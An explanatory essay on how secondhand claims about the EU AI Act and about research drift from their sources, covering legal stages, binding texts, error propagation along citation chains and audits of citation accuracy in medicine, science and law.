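# How secondhand claims about AI law drift from their sources

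## Secondhand claims about laws and studies, and the ways they go wrong

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, bans AI systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. That is a fair summary of one line in the Act. Anyone can read the legal text, but it is quicker to read and repeat a law firm's briefing, a news story or a government web page about it. Claims about AI laws, and about studies of AI, pass from writer to writer this way and can change as they go.

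Small changes in wording can distort a claim about the EU AI Act's ban on AI that infers workers' emotions. A claim that omits the exception for medical and safety uses is false. Without the word "workers'", the ban appears to cover shops, cinemas and phones, where the Act regulates emotion recognition as a high-risk use but does not forbid it. Saying the Act "will ban" the practice makes employers seem to have time left, though the ban has applied since February 2025. If the claim names the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, instead of the AI Act, readers will look for the rule in a law that does not contain it.

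Some omissions are harmless. In Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, a law firm's online copy of the provision, the ban also covers "education institutions" and binds companies that sell such systems as well as employers that use them. The short sentence leaves out both points, but neither omission misleads the reader about offices. Leaving out the exception is worse, because the reader will get a real case wrong. A rough test of any paraphrase is whether some case would be decided differently under it than under the original.

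The European Commission, the EU's executive body, lists nine banned practices on its summary page, *AI Act*. One entry reads "emotion recognition in workplaces and education institutions", with no exception. This is defensible as a heading in a list, but a writer who takes the list as the rule could wrongly report the ban as absolute.

### Basic terms

A *primary source* is the text a claim is about, such as the official version of a statute or the original paper. For EU legislation, the only authentic text since July 2013 is the one in the electronic Official Journal, the EU's gazette, according to the Publications Office of the European Union's *Legal notice*. After an amendment, the EU also prepares a merged text with all the changes worked in. This is a "documentation tool" with no legal effect, according to *Consolidation*, a help page on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Most people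 sensibly read the merged text anyway, but in a dispute the Official Journal is the version that counts.

A *secondhand claim* is a statement about what a primary source says that the writer took from another account of it. If a newsletter bases its description of the emotion-recognition ban on the Commission's page, a consultant relies on the newsletter, and a blogger relies on the consultant, the four texts form a *citation chain*. Chains can also branch. When several reports that seem separate derive from one source, that source is their *common root*.

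*Drift* is a change in a claim's meaning, scope, certainty or legal status as people pass it on. One writer can cause it by dropping an exception, even if everyone afterward copies that version accurately. *Fidelity* is how closely a citing sentence matches the content of its source. A *hedge* is wording that limits the strength or scope of a claim, such as "may", "in most cases" or "among the 40 firms surveyed".

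*Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) separates technical slips, such as a misspelled author or a wrong page number, from *quotation errors*, where the source does not support the claim. The term covers paraphrase as well as words inside quotation marks. A major error seriously misrepresents the source. In one early audit, De Lacey and colleagues found a confident statement about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome that was cited to sources that did not mention the syndrome. A minor error gets a detail wrong, such as writing "42 patients" when the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

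A *secondary quotation* cites a text that only reports the claim from elsewhere, such as a review article cited for a figure that somebody else measured. Many auditors count this as an error even when the figure is right. A reader who follows the reference does not find the original evidence, and secondary quotations have high error rates. Counting all these kinds of error together, Baethge and Jergas put the rate in medicine at about one quotation in six.

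Secondhand claims about law can also get either the citation or the content wrong. If a writer miscopies the AI Act's number, 2024/1689, as 2024/1698, readers will notice that they have been sent to the wrong document. Reporting a ban as having no exceptions when it does is a worse mistake, because if the number, article and paragraph are all correct, readers have no reason to check the claim.

### Kinds of drift

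The laws and studies in these examples do not exist.

- Dropped condition or exception: "Firms must report failures that injure someone" becomes "Firms must report failures."
- Widened scope: "One chatbot failed at tax questions" becomes "Chatbots fail at tax questions."
- Lost hedge: "The tool may have slowed hiring" becomes "The tool slowed hiring."
- Changed number: "Errors fell from 40% to 30%" becomes "Errors fell by 10%." (They fell by ten percentage points, or by a quarter.)
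- Wrong legal status: "A senate committee approved the bill" becomes "The senate passed the law."
- Outdated version: "The law covers firms with 50 or more staff" keeps circulating after an amendment has raised the number to 250.
- Claim attributed to the wrong text: "The regulator's handbook recommends yearly audits" becomes "The Act recommends yearly audits."

These kinds of drift overlap. Dropping an exception widens a rule, so the emotion-recognition example could go under either heading, but it is more useful to classify it by what the writer did, which was to delete a limit. A single sentence can also drift in several ways at once.

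The European Union's *Joint Practical Guide* (2015), a manual by the EU institutions' legal services for people who draft laws, warns against restating existing rules in a new act. It calls such repetition "dangerous" because any departure from the original wording may suggest that the drafters wanted a different result. Drafters can avoid this risk by leaving the old rule where it is, but journalists and policy analysts can't, because they have to paraphrase.

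Unlike the other errors in the list, an outdated version can arise without anyone changing the claim's wording, because the law changes.

### The stages of a law

A report about a law can be true at one stage of the law's progress and false at the next. The table shows the stages of the AI Act. Its dates for the negotiations, votes, signature and publication come from European Sources Online.

| Stage | What happens | AI Act | True then, false later |
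|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The Commission publishes a draft | April 2021 | "The AI Act is a Commission draft" |
| Agreed text | Negotiators for Parliament and Council settle on a compromise | 9 December 2023 | "There is a deal, but no final vote" |
| Vote | Parliament and Council each approve the text | 13 March and 21 May 2024 | "Parliament has voted and the Council has not" |
| Signature | Both institutions sign | 13 June 2024 | "The Act is not yet in the Official Journal" |
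| Publication | The text appears in the Official Journal | 12 July 2024 | "The Act is not yet in force" |
| Entry into force | The Act legally exists | 1 August 2024 | "Companies do not have to comply yet" |
| Application | People must comply with a given provision | In steps from 2 February 2025 | "Only the first chapters apply" |
| Amendment | A later law changes the text | July 2026 | "This is the current version", until the next change |

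Five of these dates fall between March and August 2024, and a careless writer could call any of them the day the EU "passed" the AI Act. "Awaiting signature" also means different things in different places. In the EU, signature is a formality that follows the decisive votes, but in an American state the governor can refuse to sign a bill that both chambers have passed, so the outcome is still open.

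The stages people most easily confuse are entry into force and application. A law *in force* legally exists, but a provision is *applicable* only once people must comply with it, which may be years later. According to the European Union's drafting guide, the gap leaves time to set up new bodies and adopt detailed measures before the duties begin. Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*, a news report from summer 2025, gave 2 August as the day the Act "officially comes into force". The Act had already been in force for a year. Another batch of its rules began to apply that day, including those for general-purpose AI models.

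The word "effective" adds to the confusion because it can refer either to a law's entry into force or to the date it starts to apply. On its page about the Act, the European Commission writes that the first eight bans "became effective" in February 2025, meaning that they became applicable. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that keeps a copy of the Act online, has used the same word for entry into force. In the summary on an older version of its *Article 113* page, the regulation becomes "effective" 20 days after publication. A reader who combined the two would have two effective dates for the bans, six months apart. The official record on EUR-Lex doesn't settle the question, since it shows the label "In force" and the date of signature but not which parts apply.

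Even careful writers' claims about a law can become wrong when the law is amended. "The rules for high-risk AI in hiring apply from 2 August 2026" was correct for two years, until the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to December 2027. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* accurately reproduces the old official timetable, and a newer Future of Life Institute page accurately reproduces the one that is now law.

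A preprint can change before a journal publishes it, and the journal can later correct or retract it, so a claim about a paper also needs a version and a date.

### What binds and what does not

The two main parts of an EU regulation are the *recitals*, numbered paragraphs in which the lawmakers give their reasons, and the numbered *articles* that follow, which contain the rules. Under the drafting guide, recitals must contain no rules and must use non-mandatory language. The English wording therefore helps readers tell them apart, since an article that imposes a duty usually uses "shall" and a recital usually uses "should".

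The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, held in *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005) that the preamble to an EU law has no binding force. Milch-Kontor, a German company, had received a refund for exporting cheese to Yugoslavia in 1990, and customs later demanded the money back because the cheese was for processing. A recital in the preamble described the refunds as calculated for products "intended for direct consumption", and a German court asked whether that ruled out processing cheese. The Court of Justice held that it did not, because a preamble cannot override the law's provisions or justify reading them in a way clearly contrary to their wording. Recitals still help where the articles are ambiguous. The British government's explanatory notes to the *European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018* say that courts usually start with the words and turn to the recitals for the purpose if the words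 leave doubt.

*Official guidance* is an authority's account of how it reads the law. In July 2026 the European Commission (2026) issued guidelines on the Act's transparency duties, with the stated aim of giving "practical guidance" to authorities and companies. The law firm McCann FitzGerald calls them "finalised, non-binding" in *AI Transparency*, and a hurried reader could easily remember "finalised" but forget "non-binding". A company that departs from the guidelines does not break the law merely by doing so.

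Non-binding texts are still relevant, though. Under Article 99 of the AI Act, member states must take the Commission's guidelines into account when they set penalties. In a customs transit case that Lexploria summarises, the Court of Justice held that national courts had to consider certain non-binding arrangements.

*Codes of practice* are voluntary commitments that companies can use to help show compliance. The European Parliament and Council describe the Act's codes as having "limited legal effect". Following one does not create a presumption that the company has complied. Technical standards can create that presumption, which is why the European Commission calls them "voluntary, but decisive for legal certainty". So "the code requires" and "the Act requires" are different claims, even when a company intends to follow both.

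Press reports, law-firm briefings and the Commission's web summaries are not legally binding. They can be accurate and very useful, but a company that breaches a duty cannot defend itself by saying that a summary left that duty out.

### Four types of legal claim

The sentence "Since February 2025 the AI Act has stopped employers from reading their workers' moods" makes four claims, and each needs a different check.

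One claim is that the text of the Act contains a ban on inferring emotions at work. Checking it requires reading the whole provision, including its exceptions, in the version that was law on the relevant date. Cross-references need care because a reference from one EU act to another normally means the other act as later amended.

The date is a claim about *status*. It is set in Article 113, at the end of the Act, and in any later law that has changed it, not in the article that contains the ban. Amending laws are hard to read because they consist largely of instructions to replace one passage with another, and EU Law Analysis' *How to read EU legislation?* recommends the merged version for that reason. Once an amending law has made its changes, the duties belong to the original act as amended, so a writer who attributes them to the amending law is citing the wrong text, even though the rule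 is right.

Whether a "mood" is an emotion is a question of *interpretation*. Freshfields, another law firm, reports that the Commission's guidelines count anger, happiness, sadness, fear, surprise and disgust as emotions. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* says that, in the Commission's interpretation, the ban applies only if four conditions are all met. Checking claims like these means finding out whose interpretation it is and what authority they have. The Commission's view carries more weight than a law firm's, and a judgment of the Court of Justice outranks both.

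"Has stopped" is a claim about effects, so confirming it would take evidence of what employers did before and after the ban, which the text of the law can't provide. Laws sometimes contain claims about effects too, which makes it easy to cite them for more than they can support. In a recital to the 2026 regulation, the European Parliament and Council write that "data indicates" that a duty to ensure staff understand AI created an extra compliance burden, particularly for smaller firms. The recital doesn't identify any data, so while it is good evidence of why the lawmakers changed the duty, it is weak evidence of how much the duty burdened firms.

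## What repetition does to accuracy and to evidential weight

Each time a writer repeats a claim about a law, they may introduce an error. Repetition also makes the claim look better supported than it is, because a reader who sees it in ten places may count ten pieces of evidence when there is only one.

### Errors along a chain

If each writer in a citation chain misstates a claim with probability e, errors at different links are independent, and nobody corrects them, the claim survives n links with probability (1 − e)^n. At an error rate of 8%, 78% of claims survive three links and 66% survive five. At 16.9%, 57% survive three links and 40% survive five. Both rates come from audits of citations in medicine and only illustrate the arithmetic, because nobody has measured the rate for writing about AI law.

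The formula appears in *A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony* (1699), in which the English churchman George Hooper compared a report to money due in the future. At 6% interest, a sum payable in 12 years is worth about half as much today. Likewise, if each teller passes on 100/106 of the certainty received, about half of it is lost after 12 tellings. At 100/101, a rate Hooper thought fair for written copies, losing half takes about 70 successive copies.

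Real errors are not independent, because writers misstate provisions with nested exceptions more often than plain ones. If half of all claims are plain and never misstated, and the other half are difficult and misstated 16% of the time at each link, the average error rate is still 8%. But 71% of claims are still accurate after five links instead of 66%, and all the errors are in the difficult half. A plain claim can therefore be repeated more times than the average suggests before it becomes unreliable, and a technical one fewer times.

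A writer who goes back to the original source avoids inheriting earlier writers' errors. If the fourth of five writers reads the statute, only the fourth and fifth can introduce an error that reaches the reader. With an 8% chance of error per writer, the claim's chance of arriving intact rises from 66% to 85%.

The chance that a report is right also has a floor, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. As a chain of witnesses grows, the probability of the fact falls towards what it was before anyone testified. For a yes-or-no question where both answers seemed equally likely at the start, such as whether a governor signed a bill, that floor is 50%. At an error rate of 16.9% per report, only 40% of claims get through five reports without an error. A second error can undo the first, so the fifth report is right 56% of the time,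 which is little better than chance.

How fast accuracy decays depends on how a claim is copied. In *Of Unphilosophical Probability*, the philosopher David Hume considered the worry that ancient history must eventually lose all its force as evidence because it reaches us through countless copies. He answered that the links are all of one kind and depend on "the fidelity of Printers and Copyists". Hume was explaining why people still believe in Julius Caesar, but his answer also applies to accuracy. If one copy in 10,000 spoils a passage, 99% of passages survive a hundred copies. This roughly describes websites that paste in an article of the AI Act, but not writers who paraphrase it.

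### Why a copy cannot add information

Information theory has a general result about chains, the *data-processing inequality*. Let X be what the source says, Y a first report of it, and Z a second report whose author used only the first. Then

I(X;Y) ≥ I(X;Z).

Here I(X;Y) is the *mutual information* between X and Y, which *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) define as the reduction in uncertainty about X that comes from knowing Y. The inequality means that the second report can contain no more information about the source than the first. According to the proof notes in *The fundamental thermodynamic bounds on finite models* (2019), the two sides are equal only if the second report keeps all the information the first had about the source.

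If a newsletter describes the emotion-recognition ban without its medical exception, nobody can recover the exception by studying the newsletter. A blogger might restore it after reading the Act, or from memory of an earlier reading. The blog post then depends on more than the newsletter, so the inequality doesn't apply to it.

### Ten reports with a common root

Under Bayes' rule, the odds that a claim is true after a report equal the odds before it multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*. This ratio is the probability of getting such a report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false.

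Suppose a reader thinks a bill is as likely to exempt small firms as not. One report says that it does, and such a report is five times as likely if the exemption exists as if it doesn't. The odds of an exemption rise from 1:1 to 5:1, a probability of 83%. Ten independent reports of the same quality would multiply the original odds by 5 ten times, which gives 9,765,625:1.

Now suppose that nine of the ten authors copied the first. A copyist who never opens the bill will write the same sentence whether or not the exemption exists, so each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1. The combined ratio is 5 × 1^9 = 5, so the odds stay at 5 to 1 and the ten reports count as one.

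Most groups of authors fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose each of the nine later authors checks the bill with probability v and otherwise copies, and that those who check are right five times out of six, which keeps the likelihood ratio at 5, and publish what they find. The reader cannot tell who checked. A later author reports the exemption with probability 1 − v/6 if it exists and 1 − 5v/6 if it doesn't. Each later report that agrees with the first therefore multiplies the odds by (1 − v/6) / (1 − 5v/6).

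| Chance v that a later author checks | Factor for each later report | Odds after ten agreeing reports | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 to 1 | 83% |
| 0.1 | 1.07 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 1.16 | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 1.57 | 292 to 1 | 99.7% |
| 1 | 5 | 9,765,625 to 1 | over 99.9999% |

At v = 0.2, the ten reports together are weaker evidence than two independent ones, which would give odds of 25 to 1. Much of the value of checking is lost when authors don't mention it. On average, almost two of the nine later authors checked, and if the reader knew that exactly two had, the odds would be 125 to 1.

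These odds of millions to one are still too high. The calculation assumes that an author who found no exemption would publish that finding where the reader could see it. If such authors drop the subject instead, the reader sees only the ones who agree, and their agreement is weaker evidence. The calculation also assumes that the authors who check make independent mistakes, but a badly drafted clause could mislead all of them in the same way.

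The philosopher Alvin Goldman raised the same problem about experts. In *Experts* (2001), he asks whether a layperson facing two disagreeing experts should side with the one who has more support among their colleagues. He describes a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and a rumour that someone hears from four people who all accepted it uncritically. The extra voices seem to add no evidence in either case. Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replied that the principle behind these examples does not always hold, and gave a qualified defence of siding with the larger number. People who copy a claim can add evidence if they are selective about what they copy. A blogger who never opens the bill but ignores the newsletter's wilder claims provides a little evidence by repeating this one.

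### What misprints reveal about copying

Shared mistakes give some indirect indication of how often authors check the sources they cite. In his book *Sociobiology*, the biologist Edward O. Wilson misquoted the title of a pair of articles by W. D. Hamilton. Broadus (1983), in *An investigation of the validity of bibliographic citations*, looked at 148 later papers that cited both the book and the articles, and found that 23% repeated Wilson's error. The other 77% may include copyists too, since authors can also copy a correct title. After looking further at the evidence, Broadus doubted that the authors had meant to deceive anyone.

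Simkin and Roychowdhury, two electrical engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, later used misprints to estimate how often citations are copied. *Read before you cite!* examined about 4,300 citations of a 1973 physics paper. Of these, 196 contained a misprint, but there were only 45 different misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times.

The estimate of how many authors consulted the original is based on the assumption that an author who repeats someone else's misprint probably copied it. On that assumption, 45 authors introduced a new misprint and 151 copied an old one, so the average misprint spread to about 3.4 further papers. Correct references should spread at about the same rate, because a wrong page number looks no different from a right one to a person copying it. So for every author who took the reference from the original, about 3.4 took it from another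 paper. This means about 23% of authors went to the original, or 22% after a correction for new misprints that copyists add.

Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011), in *Theory of citing*, applied the method to twelve well-known physics papers and got estimates from 11% to 58%. Their simulations showed that chance could explain this spread if the true share was about 20% for every paper. They concluded that authors copy about 70 to 90% of scientific citations from other papers' reference lists.

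Some authors could have made the same slip by accident. *Mutations of citations*, in The Scientist, reports that in references to another much-cited article, page numbers that are off by one are more than ten times as common as similar errors in the year. In their first paper, Simkin and Roychowdhury put the chance of an accidental match at one in 10,000 for a four-digit page number with one wrong digit. This is far too low, because there are only 36 ways to get one digit wrong. In their later account, they put the chance at one in fifty for a likely misprint. Even at that rate, accident would account for about four of the 196, and the misprint appears 78 times.

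Other corrections are small. Some authors repeated their own earlier misprints, and allowing for that raises the 23% to 29%. When Simkin and Roychowdhury looked up 88 of the misprints in the articles themselves, they found that 16 were mistakes in the citation database. The choice of famous papers matters more, because an author is more likely to come across a famous paper in someone else's reference list. For physics papers in general, Simkin and Roychowdhury estimate that about a third of citing authors consulted the original.

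Copying a reference doesn't prove that the author never read the paper. *Sloppy Science*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, suggests an innocent explanation, that a researcher may read a paper one day and look up its details elsewhere on another. The engineers Simkin and Roychowdhury answer that before the internet, copying a reference took about as much effort as typing it from the original, so people who had the paper in hand had little reason to copy. They add that anyone who followed a misprinted reference to the paper would probably have noticed the misprint. These arguments are reasonable, but they are not measurements, and Simkin and Roychowdhury concede that non-reading "cannot be rigorously proved".

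Their definition of a reader is also loose. It covers anyone who consulted a trusted source, such as a reliable database, when compiling the reference list. The misprints are therefore good evidence about where authors get their references, but much weaker evidence about what they read.

That distinction soon disappeared. In 2003 a newsletter item from the US Office of Research Integrity, *How Many Cited Papers are Not Read by Citing Authors?*, cited a report in *Nature* and said the study had found that "4 out of 5 citing authors did not read the paper". The item also gave another physicist's estimate that half of them had read it. Simkin and Roychowdhury had encouraged the stronger claim, since their abstract said that only about 20% of citers "read the original" and left their loose definition of "read" to a footnote.

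Copying a reference needn't change the claim attached to it, but copying a quotation can. Simkin and Roychowdhury describe Hoerman and Nowicke's audit of papers that quoted a passage from a book by Ortega. An earlier work by Cole and Cole had introduced three distortions into the passage, which affected its meaning. Of seven later papers that quoted the passage and cited Cole and Cole, six repeated all three distortions. Seven papers is a very small sample, but repeating a distorted quotation is closer than repeating a wrong page number to what happens when a writer copies a description of a statute from a briefing.

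The argument over unread sources returned in 2026, when arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, announced bans for people who cite papers that don't exist. 4gravitons' *Should You Read What You Cite?* (2026) argues that whether authors need to read what they cite depends on the field and the purpose of the citation. *Don't cite sources you haven't read* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, argues for a stricter rule that authors should cite only what they or a co-author have read or at least looked through. The stricter rule suits claims about a law's content, because citing a text for such a claim implies that the text supports it.

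### Testimony and hearsay

*Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a debate among philosophers over when a person may believe something on another's word. *Reductionists* require positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and those reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. *Non-reductionists* allow belief unless there is some reason for doubt.

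A reader at the end of a citation chain often knows only the last writer, so the reductionist standard is hard to meet. Critics of one version of reductionism point out that a person may have to check Alice's word against Bill's, then Bill's against Carly's, and so on in a circle or without end. A reader who checks one law-firm briefing against another has the same problem, but can avoid it by checking the statute. The non-reductionist standard is easier to meet, but signs that a claim has been relayed by several writers may be enough reason to doubt it.

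A related dispute is whether testimony can create knowledge or only pass it on. If testimony can only pass knowledge on, a writer who doesn't know what a law says cannot give others that knowledge. The usual counterexamples involve messengers who deliver accurate words without believing them. An assistant who thinks Article 5 of the AI Act is a hoax can still read it aloud correctly, and a listener can learn what it says. For secondhand claims about a text, accurate wording matters more than the messenger's beliefs.

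Courts have long been wary of copies and of reports of reports. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke describes a rule of English law in his day under which a court would accept an attested copy of a record as proof, but not a copy of that copy, however credible the witnesses. The rule covered documents, but Locke extends its principle to spoken testimony, saying that someone who attests "the hearsay of an hearsay" deserves less belief than the person who heard it first. The modern rule against hearsay is broader. It generally excludes a statement made outside court when a party offers it to prove what it asserts, though there are many exceptions. One reason for the rule is that the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made the statement.

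Locke also complains that people trust a claim more as it gets older and more writers repeat it, even though a claim that rests on one witness can never be stronger than that witness. He was thinking mainly of history, where the original may be lost. The text of a statute is usually online, so writers who rely on a copy of a copy mostly do so to save time.

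## Audits of citations in science and in law

Misprints can show where an author got a reference, but someone has to read the source to find out whether it supports the claim. Medical researchers have done this since the 1980s, usually for journals in their own specialty, and others have done it for general science and history. Legal scholars have also studied footnotes, but mostly to answer other questions.

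### How an audit works

An auditor draws a random sample of references from articles in chosen journals and compares each cited source with the sentence that cites it. The auditor then grades each citation, usually as correct or as containing a minor or major error.

*Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) gives an example of a minor error. An article reported that blood retinol levels had no association with later cancer, but the cited study had looked only at breast cancer.

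A lawyer might grade the omission of "breast" from the retinol finding more harshly. It widens the scope of the claim, just as omitting "workers'" does in a description of the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition. Anyone applying the medical scale to claims about statutes would first have to decide whether widening the scope still counts as minor.

Two people who grade the same citations usually agree. Researchers measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when graders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa averaged 0.73 in the seven studies for which Baethge and Jergas found a figure. But in one audit of surgical journals it was only 0.26 for minor errors, so rates of major errors are probably more reliable than rates of minor ones.

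### The rate in medicine

Baethge and Jergas pooled 46 audits covering 32,074 quotations in 22 medical fields. They estimate that 16.9% of quotations are wrong in some way (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%). They also estimate that 8.0% contain major errors, 7.8% contain minor errors, and 5.3% are secondary quotations. These three figures do not add up to 16.9%, because each comes from a different set of studies and some auditors count secondary quotations as minor errors.

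The confidence interval describes the uncertainty about the average, but individual audits vary far more. The 95% *prediction interval*, the range in which a further audit's result would probably fall, runs from 5% to 46%. In Mogull's recalculation of 15 audits, the rate was 4.1% for a set of psychiatry journals and 34.2% for a set of orthopaedic ones. In a second orthopaedic audit, of articles from a year or two later, it was 17.9%. Two journals appeared in both orthopaedic samples and their rates hardly differed, so the choice of the other journals may explain most of the gap.

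"About one in six" is therefore a fair summary for medicine as a whole but a poor guide to any particular journal. Knowing a journal's prestige does not help much either, since Baethge and Jergas found only a weak correlation between slightly fewer errors and a higher impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal.

The audits also show no improvement over time in quotations published from 1984 to 2022. The fitted trend is almost exactly flat, and its uncertainty range is narrow enough to rule out a dramatic improvement in recent years, but not a small one. Starting from 17%, that range would allow the rate to fall to about 13% or rise to about 20% over a decade.

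### How 25% became 17%

An earlier review by the same two researchers, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), put the total error rate much higher, at 25.4%. Most of the difference comes from the different denominators used in the two reviews, so it is not evidence that medical authors became far more careful in ten years.

Many auditors divided the number of wrong citations by the number of references and called the result a percentage. This overstates the error rate, because an article can cite the same reference several times. Mogull divided the same 804 errors both ways. Dividing by 3,337 references gives 0.241, which looks like 24%, while dividing by an estimated 5,535 citations gives 14.5%.

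He estimated the number of quotations because most auditors had not reported it. In four studies that reported it, authors cited each reference 1.66 times on average, so he multiplied the other studies' reference counts by 1.66. Baethge and Jergas later did the same with a factor of 1.56, taken from 14 studies. When they applied this method to the 28 studies in their first review, the rate fell from 25.4% to 17.0%.

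| Review | Studies | Errors divided by | Secondary quotations | Total error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jergas and Baethge, 2015 | 28 | Mostly references | Included where reported | 25.4% |
| The same studies, recalculated in 2025 | 28 | Quotations, partly estimated | Included where reported | 17.0% |
| Mogull, 2017 | 15 | Quotations, partly estimated | Excluded where possible | 14.5% |
| Baethge and Jergas, 2025 | 46 | Quotations, partly estimated | Included where reported | 16.9% |

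The lower figures may be slightly too low. The error rate averaged 12.7% in the 22 studies where Baethge and Jergas had to estimate the number of quotations, and 21.5% in the other 24. They take the gap as a sign that their method is conservative, but it may also mean that the method overcorrects. Some auditors who sampled references graded only one citation of each, such as the first. For those audits, the error rate should be calculated from the number of references, and multiplying that number by 1.56 understates the rate. Without that multiplication, the 12.7% would be about 20%, close to the rate in the other studies.

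Four of the audits that Mogull examined have a bias in the other direction. Their auditors recorded the worst error they found for each reference, which makes errors look more serious and perhaps more common than they are. Nobody knows exactly how far these biases cancel out. The best single estimate for medicine is one in six, though one in five would not be surprising.

The older figure, 25.4%, is still cited without an explanation of how it was calculated. Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025), in *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?*, call it "startling" and do not mention that it mostly counts errors per reference. They also misdescribe Mogull's correction, attributing the higher rates to counting articles that contain at least one error, when he corrected the count of errors per reference. Their paper is a careful one about quotation accuracy, so these mistakes suggest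 how easily a literature review can repeat a number without its definition.

### Audits outside medicine

Smith and Cumberledge (2020), in *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals*, checked 250 random citations from five prestigious journals, including *Science* and *Nature*, and found a total error rate of 25%. According to Times Higher Education, 8.5% of the citations were unsubstantiated, 3.6% were partly unsubstantiated, and 12.9% were "impossible to substantiate", meaning that no outside source could have supported the sentence. For example, some papers described their methods in a single sentence saying that the researchers had followed another paper. The cited paper could not show whether they had actually done so.

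That is a reasonable complaint about scientific writing, but it differs from saying that a source does not support a claim. Without this category, the rate is about 12%, so a writer who reports that a quarter of citations in top science journals misrepresent their sources has left out an important part of the definition.

The Times Higher Education news report contains a smaller error of its own. It first gives the sample as about 250 citations, which matches the paper's abstract, but later says that checking 500 citations took two months.

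In five leading history journals, the error rate was 24%. Historians often cite whole books, which are hard to check, so the auditors included a book only if the citation pointed to a range of fewer than 100 pages. The auditors think the true rate is probably higher.

The figures for science and history are close to the 25.4% from medicine partly by coincidence, because the studies used different methods. Smith and Cumberledge say that their result "tracks well" with those from other fields, but the medical figure falls to 17% when researchers divide by the number of quotations, and about half of the errors in the science journals belong to a category that Mogull's list of medical errors does not contain.

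Wakeling and colleagues collected citations from open-access journals and emailed the cited authors, asking each about one real citation of their own work. Of the 2,648 who replied, 16.6% disagreed that the citation was appropriate. Rates ranged from 13.1% in the physical and environmental sciences to 20.4% in engineering and technology, but the differences were not statistically significant. Wakeling and colleagues suggest that the wide variation among earlier audits may come more from their methods than from differences between fields.

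The survey's figure is very close to the 16.9% for medicine, but this too may be partly luck. Only about 2% of the authors invited took part, apparently because many email systems treated the invitation as spam, and those who answered may not be typical. "Appropriate" is also a looser standard than "accurate". Of the authors who thought the citation oversimplified their work, 44% still called it appropriate. When asked more strictly whether the article supported the statement, about 8% said that it was unrelated to the statement or contradicted it, which is about the rate of major errors in medicine.

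The authors' comments describe several familiar kinds of drift. One author said that a citing paper had presented a strong correlation as causation. Another had found that certain immune cells clear debris in young settings, but the citing paper had left out "young".

The survey also suggests that errors are more likely when a citation concerns a background point of the cited article. Only 39% of authors called such citations appropriate, compared with 83% for citations of a central point. A paper's introduction often describes other people's findings or a law in passing, and a writer who cites the paper for that description relies on the part its authors probably checked least.

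### What an audit leaves out

In an error rate, a wrong patient count and a reversed conclusion each count as one error. Grading errors as major or minor helps, but the grade describes how far a claim departs from its source, and a large departure may concern an unimportant point. Baethge assessed importance separately in an audit of citations to psychiatric papers. He judged 21% of the wrong quotations to be highly important to the message of the citing paper, 74% to be of intermediate importance and 5% to be negligible. These ratings did not measure harm, and Baethge and Jergas say there is little firm evidence about the harm that misquotation does.

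An audit of this kind also cannot show how errors spread. It grades each citation separately, so it counts ten errors whether ten authors copied one mistake from the same review article or each misread a paper themselves. The remedies would differ, because correcting the review might have prevented the copied errors but not the misreadings.

A false claim can also pass a citation audit, because auditors check claims against the cited source, and in a long citation chain that source may already contain the error. For example, a consultant might report the emotion-recognition ban as absolute and cite the European Commission's summary page, which leaves out the exceptions. An auditor would find the claim there and record a secondary quotation at most.

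Most of the medical audits looked at original research articles in peer-reviewed journals. Few covered reviews, editorials or reports published outside journals, and much writing on AI policy appears in such reports. One of the 46 studies examined mental health policy documents, but a single study from another field is not enough to estimate a rate for policy writing.

Citation errors that people notice mostly stay in print. In the survey by Wakeling and colleagues, 46% of authors said they had come across an inappropriate citation of their work and done nothing about it. Only 11% had ever taken action. The most common step was to write to the citing paper's authors, and about 3% had contacted a journal's editor.

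### Footnotes in law reviews

Students edit most American law reviews. They expect authors to support almost every statement with a footnote and may add footnotes themselves. Legal scholars disagree about how well this protects against errors. Harrison and Mashburn (2015), in *Citations, Justifications, and the Troubled State of Legal Scholarship*, cite Barton, who argues that a footnoted statement in a law review is "extremely likely to be true" because the editors insist on support. They also cite Mitchell, who replies that neither the editors nor the legal scholars who write the articles have the expertise to judge empirical research.

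Both could be right about different claims. A student with a statute open can see whether section 4 contains an exception. The same student might confirm that a paper reports a 12% fall in hiring but be unable to tell whether the study was any good. Even a thorough check of this kind shows only that the source contains the statement.

Harrison and Mashburn examined how other scholars cited articles published in 2003 by the main law reviews of 99 leading American law schools. In only two of the 100 citations they looked at did the citing author clearly respond to the earlier work or build on it. About half of the other 98 supported an assertion of fact or opinion by pointing out that someone else had asserted it too, which Harrison and Mashburn call a version of hearsay. The rest, which they call "casual notation", had little connection to any specific claim.

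Judges used the articles somewhat more. In 18 of 100 citations by courts, the article's reasoning seemed to have influenced the decision. In 54, the court used the article for a description or a fact, and in the other 28 it seemed to do neither. A smaller second sample gave similar results, with one substantive citation out of 50 by scholars and five out of 50 by courts. Harrison and Mashburn admit that the categories are subjective and that others might draw them differently.

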